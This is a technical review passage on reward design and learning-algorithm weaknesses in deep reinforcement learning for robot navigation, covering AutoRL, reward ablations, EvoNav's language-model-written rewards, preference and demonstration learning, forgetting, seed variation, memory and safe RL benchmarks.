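An audit can't show whether a different reward would have produced a better navigation policy. To test that, researchers train policies with different rewards and compare them in simulation, where they can keep the robot and the buildings the same.

### AutoRL against hand tuning

In 2018 Chiang and colleagues compared AutoRL's policies with policies they had tuned by hand. They tested both in three simulated office buildings with 7 to 30 times the floor area of the training map, and ran each test 100 times.

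| Task | Measure | AutoRL | Hand-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2P | True objective in training | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| P2P | Success in new buildings | 89% | 86.5% |
| PF | True objective in training | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| PF | Success in new buildings | 98.7% | 88.3% |

AutoRL's lead in training is large for both tasks, but for P2P it shrinks to 2.5 percentage points in the new buildings. With 300 drives per policy, chance alone could easily produce a gap that small, but it is unlikely to explain the PF gap of 10.4 points.

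Chiang and colleagues used longer episodes for testing than for training, which may have narrowed the P2P gap by giving the hand-tuned policy time to complete its longer paths. For example, a robot that needs 120 seconds to reach its goal would fail in a 100-second training episode but succeed in a long enough test.

The paths are longer because the hand-tuned policies twirl, alternating between driving forwards and backwards, while AutoRL's policies drive smoothly forwards. The lidar can't detect anything behind the robot, including obstacles in its path when it reverses. The network receives only the last few scans, which cover less than a second, so it soon has no record of an obstacle the robot has turned away from. Chiang and colleagues give this as the reason for the lower PF success rate.

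Success rate doesn't reveal twirling because it counts only arrivals. A robot that twirls for 15 metres to reach a goal 10 metres away scores the same as one that drives straight there. A common alternative is SPL (success weighted by path length), which multiplies each success by the shortest possible distance divided by the distance driven. The twirling robot would score 0.67. But a robot that reversed all the way along the shortest path would still get the maximum SPL of 1.

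Both PF policies used the same four reward terms with different settings. None penalises turning or reversing, so AutoRL's smooth driving didn't come from a smoothness term. The robot can drive forwards at 1 m/s but backwards at only 0.2 m/s, so reversing prolongs the penalties for time and distance. AutoRL's policy may have learned to avoid those penalties better.

The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the reward, because AutoRL also tuned the network sizes and, for PF, the waypoint spacing and reach radius. If the hand-tuned policy used a different radius, it was also tested differently. AutoRL also made 1,000 attempts at the reward, far more than anyone would make by hand.

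Chiang and colleagues saw fewer bad trials when they varied the network sizes than when they varied the reward, which is some evidence that the reward matters. However, the network search had an advantage because it began with the best reward from the reward search.

### Four rewards and two algorithms

Miranda, Neto and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation by Reward Shaping*, isolated the reward better. They kept the network, the training maps and the number of episodes fixed, and trained policies on four rewards, first with TD3 and then with SAC. Three of the rewards came from earlier papers. Their own gives +100 for arriving and −200 for a collision or a timeout. At every other step it gives

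$$\frac{G}{d}+l+v-|\omega|,$$

where $G$ is the area newly added to a map since the last measurement, $d$ the distance to the goal, $l$ the shortest lidar reading in front of the robot, $v$ its forward speed and $\omega$ its turning speed. The first term should help the robot escape dead ends, since it earns nothing for going over the same ground again. The policy never receives the map, which serves only to calculate the reward during training.

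The table gives success rates on three unfamiliar maps, with TD3 first and SAC second.

| Reward | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and collision only | 56.2%, 64.8% | 36.6%, 45.2% | 33.8%, 31.6% |
| With terms for speed | 63.4%, 80.2% | 51.4%, 61.0% | 18.2%, 35.6% |
| With terms for speed and clearance | 81.6%, 88.8% | 54.2%, 61.6% | 38.4%, 34.2% |
| With newly mapped area, space ahead and speed | 86.4%, 95.2% | 57.2%, 83.0% | 42.0%, 59.4% |

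The simplest reward, which is the closest to the true objective, did worst in five of the six comparisons. This fits the optimal-reward argument about learners with limited training.

The algorithm mattered about as much as the reward. On map 2, switching from TD3 to SAC raised the success rate with the new reward by 26 percentage points, a larger gain than any change of reward produced under TD3. The ranking of the rewards also depended on the algorithm. On map 3, the reward with speed terms ranked last under TD3 but second under SAC.

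If lidar readings are in metres, the winning reward may favour parking over reaching the goal. A parked robot with 2 metres of free space ahead receives +2 per step. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, its return over a 500-step episode is about 197, even after the timeout penalty. A robot that drives at full speed with the same space ahead and arrives after 20 steps gets about 127, leaving out the mapping term. The trained policy can't have parked often on map 1, where it succeeded 95% of the time. On map 3 it failed in 41% of attempts. Miranda and colleagues don't separate timeouts from collisions, so some of those failures could be robots that stopped making progress.

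An ablation is an experiment that changes one component and keeps the others fixed. Unlike a comparison of separately developed robots, it can show that the reward caused a difference, but only for the algorithms, network and maps tested. Miranda and colleagues compared each reward as a whole. They took the arrival and collision amounts from each earlier paper, so their new reward differs from the others in several ways at once, and the results don't show which difference helped.

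The results may also depend on luck in training. Miranda and colleagues report one score for each combination of reward and algorithm, with no variation between training runs. They made 500 attempts per map, from only 15 pairs of start and goal positions. More attempts give a more precise score for that policy, but training again with different random numbers could produce a better or worse policy. The same applies to their test in a second, more realistic simulator, where the policy trained with the new reward succeeded in 91% of 200 drives on one map and the policy trained with the best earlier reward in 83.5%. They calculate a 90% chance that their method is better, but this accounts only for luck in the drives.

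### Learning the task before the behaviour

The order in which a policy learns the terms of a reward can matter even if the final reward stays the same. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* tests this by dividing the reward into task terms, which help the robot reach its goal, and behaviour terms such as smoothness:

$$r=(1-w)\,r_{\text{task}}+w\,r_{\text{behaviour}}.$$

Conventional training uses the target value of $w$ from the start. The paper's two-stage curriculum keeps $w$ at 0 until the task reward stops improving, then raises it to its target over 200,000 steps. The replay buffer stores the two parts of the reward separately, so the algorithm can recalculate the reward for old transitions as $w$ changes.

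One of the experiments uses a simulated mobile robot that receives two lidar scans, its position and speed, the goal and a reference path, and outputs accelerations. The robot gets an unweighted bonus of +10 for reaching the goal. The task term rewards progress along the path, and the behaviour terms reward a speed of 1.2 m/s, low acceleration and staying near the path. A collision ends the episode but is not penalised, because in preliminary tests a penalty mainly hindered exploration and didn't improve the final policies.

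The curriculum raised the success rate from 52.4% to 65.8%. These figures are averages over two algorithms (SAC and TD3) and three target weights, with three training runs of each combination.

Learning all the terms together can fail because a robot can earn reward from the behaviour terms without learning to reach anything. A robot arm, for example, can save energy by staying still. In the paper's robot-arm tasks, giving the behaviour terms a weight of 0.25 from the start led to a success rate of 62.1%, compared with 97.6% under the curriculum. At a weight of 0.75, almost every policy failed with either method, so the choice of weight is less critical with the curriculum but still matters.

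The mobile robot's full reward also has a loophole. Because the robot's actions are accelerations, it can keep driving in a circle at constant speed with its actions at zero. With $w$ at 0.5, a robot that circles near the path at 1.2 m/s earns at least 0.5 per step for its speed and smoothness. After 20 steps it has earned as much as the arrival bonus, and an episode can last 300 steps. The behaviour terms create this problem. The progress term is sound, unlike the badly written one that the circling bicycle exploited.

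*Decoupling Task and Behavior* reports a milder conflict between reward and task success, without circling. Policies trained conventionally with TD3 earned a slightly higher average reward than those trained with the curriculum, but their success rates were the same or lower. They also used gentler actions and took slightly longer over each episode. The curriculum probably works because a policy that already drives to its goal has to give up a habit that earns reward before it can discover that loitering earns more.

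This explanation fits another of the paper's tests. When the arrival bonus shrank along with the task term in the second stage, the SAC policy had trouble learning the task, because it could get more reward by optimising only the behaviour terms.

The results also varied a lot between training runs. At the highest target weight, the curriculum version of TD3 had an average reward of 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and ordinary SAC had an average of 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Each average covers only three runs, so one failed run can change it considerably.

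### Rewards written by language models

AutoRL could only adjust the weights of terms that people had chosen. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, had a language model write the whole reward function as Python code. It starts from a simple example and produces eight candidates, which the system improves in three stages:

1. For ten generations, the language model modifies and combines the candidates without training any policies. The system uses each candidate to rank recorded trajectories, ten in each of 100 scenarios, and measures how well this ranking agrees with a fixed rule. The rule puts success first, then progress, then collisions.
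2. For 16 rounds, the system trains a small policy on each candidate for 8,000 steps. The language model receives the policy's success rate, travel time, path length and two measures of closeness to people, and edits the code to correct weaknesses.
3. For three rounds, it does the same with full-size policies trained for 10 million steps.

The first two stages need little compute and rule out bad ideas before the compute-intensive training begins. This matters because a reward can only really be judged by the policy it produces, which is why AutoRL's search took 12 days.

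The simulated robot crosses a 12-metre square with up to 20 people, who avoid one another but ignore the robot. Zhao and colleagues compared EvoNav with the hand-designed reward of CrowdNav++, an earlier navigation method, and with Eureka and CARD, two other methods in which language models write rewards. All four used the same network and training procedure. These are the results when people's sizes and speeds varied and they could change their goals partway:

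| Measure | CrowdNav++ | Eureka | CARD | EvoNav |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 89.4% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 93.2% |
| Collision | 7.9% | 10.0% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Timeout | 2.8% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Time spent in people's predicted positions | 4.2% | 7.3% | 7.2% | 7.7% |

EvoNav had the fewest collisions but spent the most time where people were about to walk. In the easier setting, where people kept their goals, success rose from 94.0% with the hand-designed reward to 95.6% with EvoNav, but intrusion time nearly tripled, from 3.1% to 8.9%. An illustration in the paper shows the CrowdNav++ policy intruding on people and the EvoNav policy keeping its distance, which may be accurate for that one scene but is the opposite of the average result.

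Most of the gain in success rate came from the second stage, with the rate rising from 90.1% after the first stage to 92.9% after the second and 93.2% after the third. The third stage reduced collisions from 5.9% to 4.5%, while timeouts rose from 1.4% to 2.3%.

Zhao and colleagues report that a search with EvoNav costs $4.81, compared with $18.02 for CARD. EvoNav used ten times as much language-model text but only 9.2 hours of GPU time instead of 36. It isn't clear how many full training runs this includes, because the paper describes the last stage as reserved for a small subset of candidates, but its algorithm trains all eight in each of the three rounds.

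The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In a separate comparison of language models, the CrowdNav++ reward succeeds 84.3% of the time, and EvoNav, with the same language model as before, succeeds 91.2% of the time. This CrowdNav++ figure differs by five points from the one in the main results, where EvoNav's lead is only 3.9 points.

As printed, the example reward that starts the search contains mistakes. It calculates twice the robot's distance from its starting point minus twice the length of its last step, when it should reward progress towards the goal. A robot that stops 5 metres from its start would earn +10 at every step, the same reward as for reaching the goal. The code also uses one of the robot's coordinates as its radius. If Zhao and colleagues used this code, the search recovered from a very poor start, which is evidence for selecting rewards by their results.

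### Moving the problem into the metric

EvoNav's designers no longer have to choose the reward weights, but they still have to choose how to judge the rewards, which is often easier. For example, hovering beside the goal doesn't raise the success rate, and people can understand a success rate without knowing about discount factors. Still, part of the specification problem moves from the reward to the metrics and how the system combines them.

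The intrusion result illustrates the difficulty. The language model received the intrusion time in the last two stages but no rule for how much intrusion was acceptable in return for a higher success rate, so it made that trade-off itself when it edited and ranked the rewards. Neither the first stage nor the example reward accounted for personal space. The designers could have stated their preference more clearly by setting a limit on intrusion time, provided they could agree on a number.

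The simulator also affects what a metric means. EvoNav's simulated people never react to the robot, so they can't slow down, step aside or become annoyed. People in a real corridor might barely notice a robot that spends 7.7% of the time in their predicted positions, or they might find it intolerable, and more simulation with people who don't react can't show which.

Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that robots can have high success rates while moving jerkily and entering people's personal space. They designed a reward term to discourage this and changed only that term between the rewards they compared. It surrounds each person with a cost that falls from about 0.62 at the person's position to 0.22 at 1 metre and 0.05 at 2.6 metres. The costs of nearby people add up,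 with a cap, and a weighted average over the area around the robot gives a single number $C$. The reward at each step is

$$-15\,(C_t-C_{t-1}),$$

so the robot loses reward as it approaches people and gains reward as it moves away.

This reward term is almost potential-based shaping, so it should have little effect on which behaviour is best. A robot that passes close to someone loses reward as it approaches but regains nearly all of it as it moves away. With a discount factor of 0.99, being near people also incurs a lasting penalty of at most 0.15 per step, compared with a bonus of 10 for reaching the goal.

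Soualhi and colleagues nevertheless report that the term consistently improved their social metrics in simulation. The term may help by guiding a learner that never reaches the optimal policy. Approaching someone brings an immediate penalty, and the learner may start avoiding people before it discovers that the penalty is later cancelled. If so, longer training or a stronger algorithm could weaken the effect. A penalty on $C$ itself would express the preference more directly, though it could also make the robot avoid crowded goals.

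Their social metrics cover only successful episodes, because a collision cuts an episode short and distorts measures such as the distance kept from people. This is reasonable, but policies with different success rates are then compared on different episodes. If a policy fails in the densest crowds, its social score leaves out its hardest episodes.

### Learning the reward from preferences

People often find it easier to choose between two drives than to decide how many points a near miss should cost. Preference-based methods use such choices to learn the reward. Most assume that the probability of someone preferring drive A to drive B depends on the total rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$:

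$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}.$$

If the total is 2 for A and 1 for the alternative, the predicted chance that people choose A is 73%. Training adjusts a reward network until its predictions match the recorded choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm can then use the network's output as its reward.

Navigation researchers collect these judgements in different ways. In *CHOP* (2026), people compare trajectories for the same situation, including the one the robot drove, so they can reject it. In *HALO* (2025), people answer five yes-or-no questions about the robot's camera view, such as whether it can turn left and whether it is in immediate danger. The answers help rank possible speeds and turns. HALO's learned reward doesn't depend on the goal, so it can express how people want the robot to drive but not where.

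Other methods generate the preferences automatically. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, consider human labelling expensive and subjective, so they use written rules to compare short segments of recorded drives. The rules rank a segment without a collision above one with a collision. If both segments or neither contain a collision, the one with more progress towards the goal ranks higher. The time spent dangerously close to pedestrians only adjusts how strongly the label favours the higher-ranked segment.

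When progress decides the label, the segment with more progress normally gets 0.7 and the other 0.3, and the formula for risk can change these numbers by at most about 0.08. Suppose the robot gains a centimetre more in one segment than in another, but spends all of the first dangerously close to someone and keeps a safe distance throughout the second. The first segment still gets about 0.62 and the second about 0.38, though few pedestrians would prefer the first.

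Chen and colleagues describe their rules as a way to quantify broad social norms. The reward network can turn these rules into useful step-by-step feedback, but they are its only source of information about what people prefer. The choice of rules is also open to dispute. The SPLC and EvoNav teams both automated the reward but still had to decide by hand how bad a collision is. SPLC ranks avoiding collisions above progress, while the rule in EvoNav's first stage ranks progress higher.

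The policy in SPLC learns offline from a fixed set of recorded drives. In the recordings, a simulated robot among six pedestrians reached its goal 76.2% of the time and collided 23.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues report that their learned reward consistently improved performance over earlier methods on standard metrics. These improvements are evidence that the rules produce a useful reward, but even if the improvements are large, people would still have to judge whether the robot behaves politely.

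### Learning from demonstrations

With demonstrations, nobody has to choose reward weights or compare behaviours. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers a reward from a few expert drives by looking for one under which they would score well. Behaviour cloning, a simpler approach, trains the policy to copy the demonstrated actions without using a reward.

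Chiang and colleagues included behaviour cloning in their P2P tests. The cloned policy used the network sizes AutoRL had found, and it was trained on 100,000 recorded steps of a robot driven by artificial potential fields. It was 92% accurate on recorded steps it hadn't trained on. In the new buildings, AutoRL's success rate was 27% higher than the cloned policy's and 71% higher than the potential fields'. If these percentages are relative, as they are in the path-following comparison, the cloned policy succeeded about 70% of the time and the potential fields about 52%. The cloned policy probably did better than the potential fields because its training data included only successful drives.

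A policy trained only on successes never learns what leads to a crash. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) adds failures to the data. Its 200,000 samples come from another trained navigation policy, with nine samples from successful drives for every one from a collision. A method called IQL–CA, which keeps the two kinds of data separate, had a collision rate 5.34% lower than behaviour cloning in the hardest test scenario. If that means percentage points, it is about eight fewer collisions in 150 drives.

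Simply mixing the successful and failed drives gave the worst success and collision rates of all the methods. Collision data helped only when the algorithm could tell which drives had failed, so someone had to define failure first. In this dataset, failure means hitting something, so a drive that reaches the goal counts as a good example even if it passes within a centimetre of a person's foot.

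## Simulation experiments on the learning algorithm's weaknesses

A policy can drive badly even when its reward is sound, because deep reinforcement learning has weaknesses that don't depend on the reward. It needs a lot of data, can lose skills during training, and produces different results from one training run to the next. It also learns to avoid collisions by having the robot collide during training. The resulting policies often fail in unfamiliar layouts and retain little of what the robot has sensed.

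### An early benchmark

Xu, Liu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation*, tested remedies for four of these weaknesses around 2022. A simulated Jackal, a small wheeled robot with a 720-beam lidar, has to drive 10 metres through one of three kinds of obstacle course:

- Static courses are fields 4.5 metres square, crowded with cylinders. There are 300 of them, and 50 serve only for testing.
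- Moving-box courses are larger and contain 10 to 15 boxes that cross at 1 to 1.5 m/s in random directions.
- Moving-wall courses have two long parallel walls that slide in opposite directions. The robot can pass only while they are moving apart.

The reward is 20 for arriving, 1 per metre of progress and −4 for a collision. In a grid search over these values, training succeeded only with the reward for progress. The policy could learn without the collision penalty, but a moderate penalty sped up learning and improved the final policy.

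The baseline is a plain network, trained with TD3, that receives only the current scan. After training on 50 static courses, it succeeded in about 90% of attempts on those courses and 65% on the test courses. Each result is the average of three training runs.

| Property | What Xu and colleagues tried | Result on test courses |
|---|---|---|
| Coping with partial observation | Networks that receive past scans | Clear gain only with moving walls |
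| Safety | A separate cost for collisions | 74% success, against 65% |
| Learning from little data | A learned model of what happens next | Worse than the baseline when data was scarce |
| Generalisation | More training courses | 43% success with 5 courses, 74% with 250 |

### The cost of data

Chiang and colleagues trained 1,000 policies for 5 million steps each, a total of 5 billion steps. At five decisions a second, that is about 32 years of driving. They report that the training took 12 days and acknowledge that AutoRL is not sample efficient. The total may be higher than 5 billion steps, because training 1,000 policies, 100 at a time for 12 hours each, would take only five days. The reported 12 days may therefore cover both of AutoRL's searches.

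One way to save data is to learn a model that predicts the next observation and let the robot practise on the predictions. Xu and colleagues tried two methods. Dyna adds predicted transitions to the replay buffer. Model predictive control (MPC) uses the model to predict many short futures and takes the first action of the best one. They also compared models that predict a single outcome with probabilistic models, which predict a range of outcomes.

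| Method | 100,000 steps | 500,000 steps | 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no model | 13% | 58% | 65% |
| Dyna, single outcome | 8% | 30% | 66% |
| MPC, single outcome | 0% | 21% | 62% |
| Dyna, probabilistic | 0% | 48% | 70% |
| MPC, probabilistic | 0% | 45% | 70% |

The models were least useful when data was scarce, which is the situation they were meant for. A model trained on few examples predicts badly, and the policy then learns from those predictions.

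Faster simulators have since cut training time much further. *FlashNav* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) runs the simulator and the learning algorithm on one graphics card. With its fastest algorithm, lidar policies for five robots first reached 100% success in training after an average of 17 to 33 seconds, depending on the robot. AutoRL needed 12 hours per policy, or 1,300 to 2,600 times as long. At FlashNav's speed, one card could train 1,000 policies in succession in 5 to 9 hours. The comparison is rough because FlashNav's times are measured only until the last 100 training episodes have all succeeded, whereas every AutoRL policy trained for a fixed 5 million steps.

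A simulator's reported speed can overstate how much it shortens training. *IR-SIM* (2026) reports up to about 2 million robot steps per second with lidar, enough to simulate AutoRL's 5 billion steps in about 40 minutes, but training would take longer because the algorithm also has to update its networks. When Wang, Qian and colleagues went from 64 parallel worlds to 1,024, their simulator ran 4 to 8 times as fast, but training sped up only 1.7 times. Reported speed also depends on what the simulator computes. *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a simulator for ships, is about 2,900 times as fast as an older program on 32 processor cores when it replays recorded actions, but about 400 times as fast when it also computes observations and collisions.

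These systems make simulated data easy to generate, but the algorithm still needs just as much of it. *Beyond Specialization* trains each policy for 100 million steps, 20 times as many as AutoRL. Each policy makes ten decisions a second, so this amounts to almost four months of driving, which is still too much to collect on a physical robot.

### Forgetting during training

A neural network stores what it learns in one set of weights, so an update that improves its driving in one situation can make it worse in another. The replay buffer reduces this problem by mixing old and new experience, but in the PRM-RL paper it holds only the latest tenth of the training run. As the policy gets better at avoiding walls, collisions become rare in the buffer, and the critic's estimates for them are corrected less often. Those estimates can then drift until the actor starts hitting walls again.

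In Chiang and colleagues' learning curves for path following, the signs of forgetting mentioned earlier appear both in the hand-tuned policy and after AutoRL's reward search, but not after the network search. Chiang and colleagues conclude that AutoRL policies do not suffer from forgetting, and note that they could have stopped the last training run sooner.

One curve is weak evidence that the network sizes reduced forgetting. AutoRL evaluates each policy at the end of its training and keeps the best, so a policy that had forgotten its skills by then would score badly and not be selected. The selected policy would therefore show little forgetting even if the network sizes made no difference. Training the selected network several more times would show whether the network sizes or the selection explains the result.

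The usual precaution is to save checkpoints and keep the best one, as the PRM-RL paper does. This gives the robot a policy from before the decline but does not fix its cause. If forgetting lowers the success rate while the return stays high, choosing the checkpoint by return will also miss the decline.

### Variation between random seeds

The random seed determines the network's initial weights, the exploration noise, and often the sequence of training maps. Small early differences can grow because the policy collects its own training data. If it happens to reach a few goals early, it has successful runs to learn from; otherwise it keeps collecting crashes.

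Results vary much more between training runs in some studies than in others. In Xu and colleagues' moving-wall courses, one network succeeded 33% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 28 points over three runs. In *Beyond Specialization*, the standard deviations over three seeds were between 1 and 4 points for policies without a route planner. All ten seeds of every FlashNav configuration reached 100% success in training, but this was measured on the training map.

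Some papers leave out unsuccessful training runs. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several kinds of memory network. Training was sometimes unstable for one of them, so its learning curve includes only the successful runs. The success rates come from the best model of each kind. These results are a reasonable guide to what a team can get by training repeatedly and keeping the best model, but they don't predict the result of a single run.

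Seed variation also makes it harder to judge searches over rewards. Suppose AutoRL's 1,000 trials had all used equally good rewards, and their scores differed only by luck, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best trial would score about 10 points above the average. AutoRL's lead over hand tuning on the training map was 30 points or more, so luck of that size can't explain all of it. But luck could plausibly explain a lead of a few points between two rewards that were each trained once.

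### Unfamiliar layouts

The training objective is the average return on the training maps, which doesn't include performance in other buildings. The simplest way to improve that performance is to train on more maps. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of static training courses from 5 to 10, 50, 100 and 250, success on the test courses rose from 43% to 54%, 65%, 72% and 74%. The gap in success rate between training and test courses fell from about 56 percentage points with 5 courses to 15 with 100, and then hardly changed.

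Those courses were all of one kind. *Beyond Specialization* instead varied the kind, using four map generators:

- Sparse maps have scattered obstacles in open space.
- Mazes have straight corridors and dead ends.
- Graph maps have corridors that meet at irregular angles.
- WFC maps join tiles into layouts such as warehouses and caverns. (WFC stands for wave function collapse, the method that fits the tiles together.)

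Each of four specialist policies trained on maps from one generator, and a fifth policy trained on maps from all the generators. The table gives their success rates on 1,000 new maps from each generator.

| Trained on | Sparse maps | Mazes | Graph maps | WFC maps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5% | 3.3% | 49.6% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| Maze | 84.6% | 75.1% | 65.5% | 41.9% | 66.8% |
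| Graph | 93.6% | 50.9% | 96.9% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| WFC | 98.7% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.1% |
| All four | 99.1% | 76.7% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

The sparse specialist collided in 96.7% of the mazes because it drove straight at the goal even when a wall was in the way. The simulator had generated new maps every million steps during its training, but none had walls to go around. The plateau that Xu and colleagues found may therefore be a limit on how much a policy can learn from more courses of the same kind. The policy trained on all four kinds of map trained for as many steps as the specialists, so its higher average came from the variety of maps rather than from more data.

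The maze specialist failed differently. Where no walls were near the goal, it overshot and then circled the goal until time ran out. It had learned a speed that worked in corridors and had never needed to stop in the open. That is probably why it circled, whereas the bicycle circled because its reward favoured circling. The progress term here penalises moving away as well as rewarding moving closer, and the paper describes no circling by the other policies, which had the same reward.

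### Limited memory

A policy without memory gives the same output whenever it receives the same observation. If the robot drives into a dead end, turns round and returns to the same spot, it will enter the dead end again. Adding the last few scans to the observation rarely prevents this, because they cover so little time.

A recurrent network, commonly a GRU (gated recurrent unit) or an LSTM (long short-term memory), carries a summary of the past from one step to the next. Xu and colleagues tested a GRU, a transformer and two simpler networks on the last four or eight scans. The baseline, which used one scan, succeeded on 65% of static courses and 67% of moving-wall courses.

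| Network | Static, 4 scans | Static, 8 scans | Moving walls, 4 scans | Moving walls, 8 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 57% | 42% | 72% | 69% |
| Convolutional | 55% | 45% | 63% | 43% |
| GRU | 51% | 43% | 82% | 78% |
| Transformer | 68% | 46% | 33% | 15% |

On static courses, past scans mostly made performance worse, because they add inputs that the network has to learn to ignore. With moving walls, the robot has to know which way the walls are going, which a single scan can't show. Randomly moving boxes also require this in principle, but there the choice of network made no significant difference. A policy that dodged boxes when they came close did about as well as one that could anticipate them. Xu and colleagues concluded that memory is needed only when a wrong long-term decision can be catastrophic.

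Later experiments gave broadly similar results, though memory mattered more in some cases. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a simulated drone flies among other aircraft. With three aircraft nearby, a policy without memory succeeded about 10% of the time, while one with an LSTM succeeded more than 75% of the time and went on to train with ten aircraft. In *Beyond Specialization*, adding a GRU raised success in mazes from 70.3% to 81.0% and made little difference elsewhere.

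*Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory* found that ordinary recurrent networks could recall the order in which landmarks appeared, but not their positions relative to the robot after it had moved. To update a remembered position, the network has to rotate and shift it as the robot turns and drives. The paper's new unit adds a multiplication that makes these transformations easier to learn. Simulated robots with a forward-facing depth camera succeeded in 78.9% of trials using the new unit, compared with 63.5% using an LSTM and 61.0% using a GRU.

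Much of that gain came from stairs, where success rose from 33.1% with the LSTM to 82.8% with the new unit. Averaged over the other three environments (mazes, pillars and pits), the LSTM succeeded 73.7% of the time and the new unit 77.5%, so the advantage is much smaller for a wheeled robot. *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026) found no practical difference between the new unit and a GRU in preliminary tests. It suggests that the reason is its lidar's wider field of view, since a robot that senses more of its surroundings at once has less to remember.

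Memory can also preserve mistakes. *MOON* (2026) studies policies that follow written directions using camera images. Keeping the full visual history rather than erasing it raised success by 27.7 points while the robot was on its route, but lowered success by 13.2 points after the robot had strayed.

A planned route helped more with dead ends than memory did. *Beyond Specialization* gave a policy the directions of the next five half-metre segments of a route computed from the map. The policy's success in mazes rose from 70.3% to 98.8%, and adding memory (a GRU) to it brought no further gain. However, this approach requires the robot to have a map and a planner.

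### Unsafe exploration and safe learning

An untrained policy has to try bad actions before the algorithm can learn that they are bad. In simulation, collisions waste only computing time, but on a real robot they can damage the robot or hurt someone.

Safe reinforcement learning usually treats the task as a constrained Markov decision process, which sets a limit on a cost separate from the reward. Lagrangian methods, which are commonly used for this training, raise the weight on that cost only after the policy has exceeded the limit. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), policies for a simulated race car exceeded the limit 81% of the time during training with the standard method. Adjusting the weight with a faster-reacting method from control engineering reduced this to 47%.

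Most experiments measure the safety of the trained policy rather than the learning algorithm's weaknesses. Xu and colleagues compared their baseline with a policy trained on a separate collision cost, with the better of their MPC methods, and with the classical planner DWA.

| Method | Success | Average length of a failed attempt | Average length of a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65% | 8.0 s | 7.5 s |
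| Separate collision cost | 74% | 16.2 s | 8.6 s |
| MPC | 70% | 55.7 s | 24.7 s |
| DWA | 43% | 88.6 s | 38.5 s |

They count longer failed attempts as safer because the robot avoided obstacles for longer. But timeouts also count as failures, so a robot that never moved would score as the safest. A collision rate would be easier to interpret.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates. A simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, drives in a 10-metre square arena with eight cylinders. At each step, the cost is 1 if an obstacle is within 0.5 metres and 0 otherwise. Coming within 0.4 metres of an obstacle counts as a collision and ends the episode.

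Their method, VIA, limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes. At a confidence level of 0.9, these are the worst tenth. If nine episodes cost 0 and one costs 20, the average cost is 2 but the CVaR is 20. This policy would satisfy a limit of 10 on the average cost but violate the same limit on the CVaR.

The comparison covers seven methods, all adapted to TD3 and trained with the same reward, with five seeds each.

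| Method | What it limits | Success | Collision | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | nothing | 76.7% | 15.0% | – |
| TD7 | nothing | 78.0% | 12.0% | – |
| SAC-Lagrangian | average cost | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 |
| RCPO | average cost | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 |
| WCSAC | CVaR | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 |
| VIA | CVaR | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 |

VIA had the best success and collision rates, but adding a constraint didn't reliably make policies safer. SAC-Lagrangian and CVaR-CPO both collided more often than plain TD3. RCPO, which limits only the average cost, did better than two of the three methods that limit CVaR, so the algorithm's details seem to matter at least as much as the kind of limit. The other methods used settings recommended in their original papers, which may not suit this task or the switch to TD3.

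A cleaner test changes only VIA's confidence level. At 0.1, which averages over nearly all episodes, VIA succeeded 86% of the time and collided 12% of the time. At 0.5, the rates were 90% and 10%, and at 0.9 they were 98.3% and 1.7%. Focusing on the worst episodes seems to help, though the size of the gain is uncertain. Each evaluation used only ten start-goal pairs. If each seed's score comes from ten drives, VIA had about four more successes and one fewer collision than RCPO in 50 drives. The paper also reports a standard deviation of 4.9 points for VIA's success rate across seeds, which can't be right because five scores capped at 100% and averaging 98.3% can't have a standard deviation above 3.8 points.

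The constraint can also fail when there is little training. *TRACE* (2026) adjusted an existing policy for following a moving target, using PPO with a 10% limit on collisions. After 200 episodes, the policy collided in 28.7% of tests and succeeded in only 12.7%. The collision rate had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points over five runs. The weight on collisions changed only once every 50 episodes, so it had little time to settle.

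### What a better reward could repair

The reward does affect some of these weaknesses. Without the progress term, Xu and colleagues' policies could not learn the task from limited data. Their collision penalty also looks too small. If a collision ends the attempt, a crash halfway along the 10-metre course scores +1, while standing still scores 0. For their "safe" method, they chose the weight on the separate cost by grid search and kept it fixed during training. This is mathematically the same as changing the collision penalty, so a better penalty in the ordinary reward might have achieved some of the same gain.

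The cost function in the VIA experiment could also be improved, because it can penalise a careful pass more than a crash. A robot that drives straight into a cylinder is in the 10 cm danger zone only briefly before the episode ends, so it may incur a cost of only one or two. A robot that spends 20 steps carefully passing a cylinder at 0.45 metres incurs a cost of 20. This difference helps to explain how SAC-Lagrangian could collide in 36% of drives with an average cost of only 3.52. An extra cost for the collision itself would correct this.

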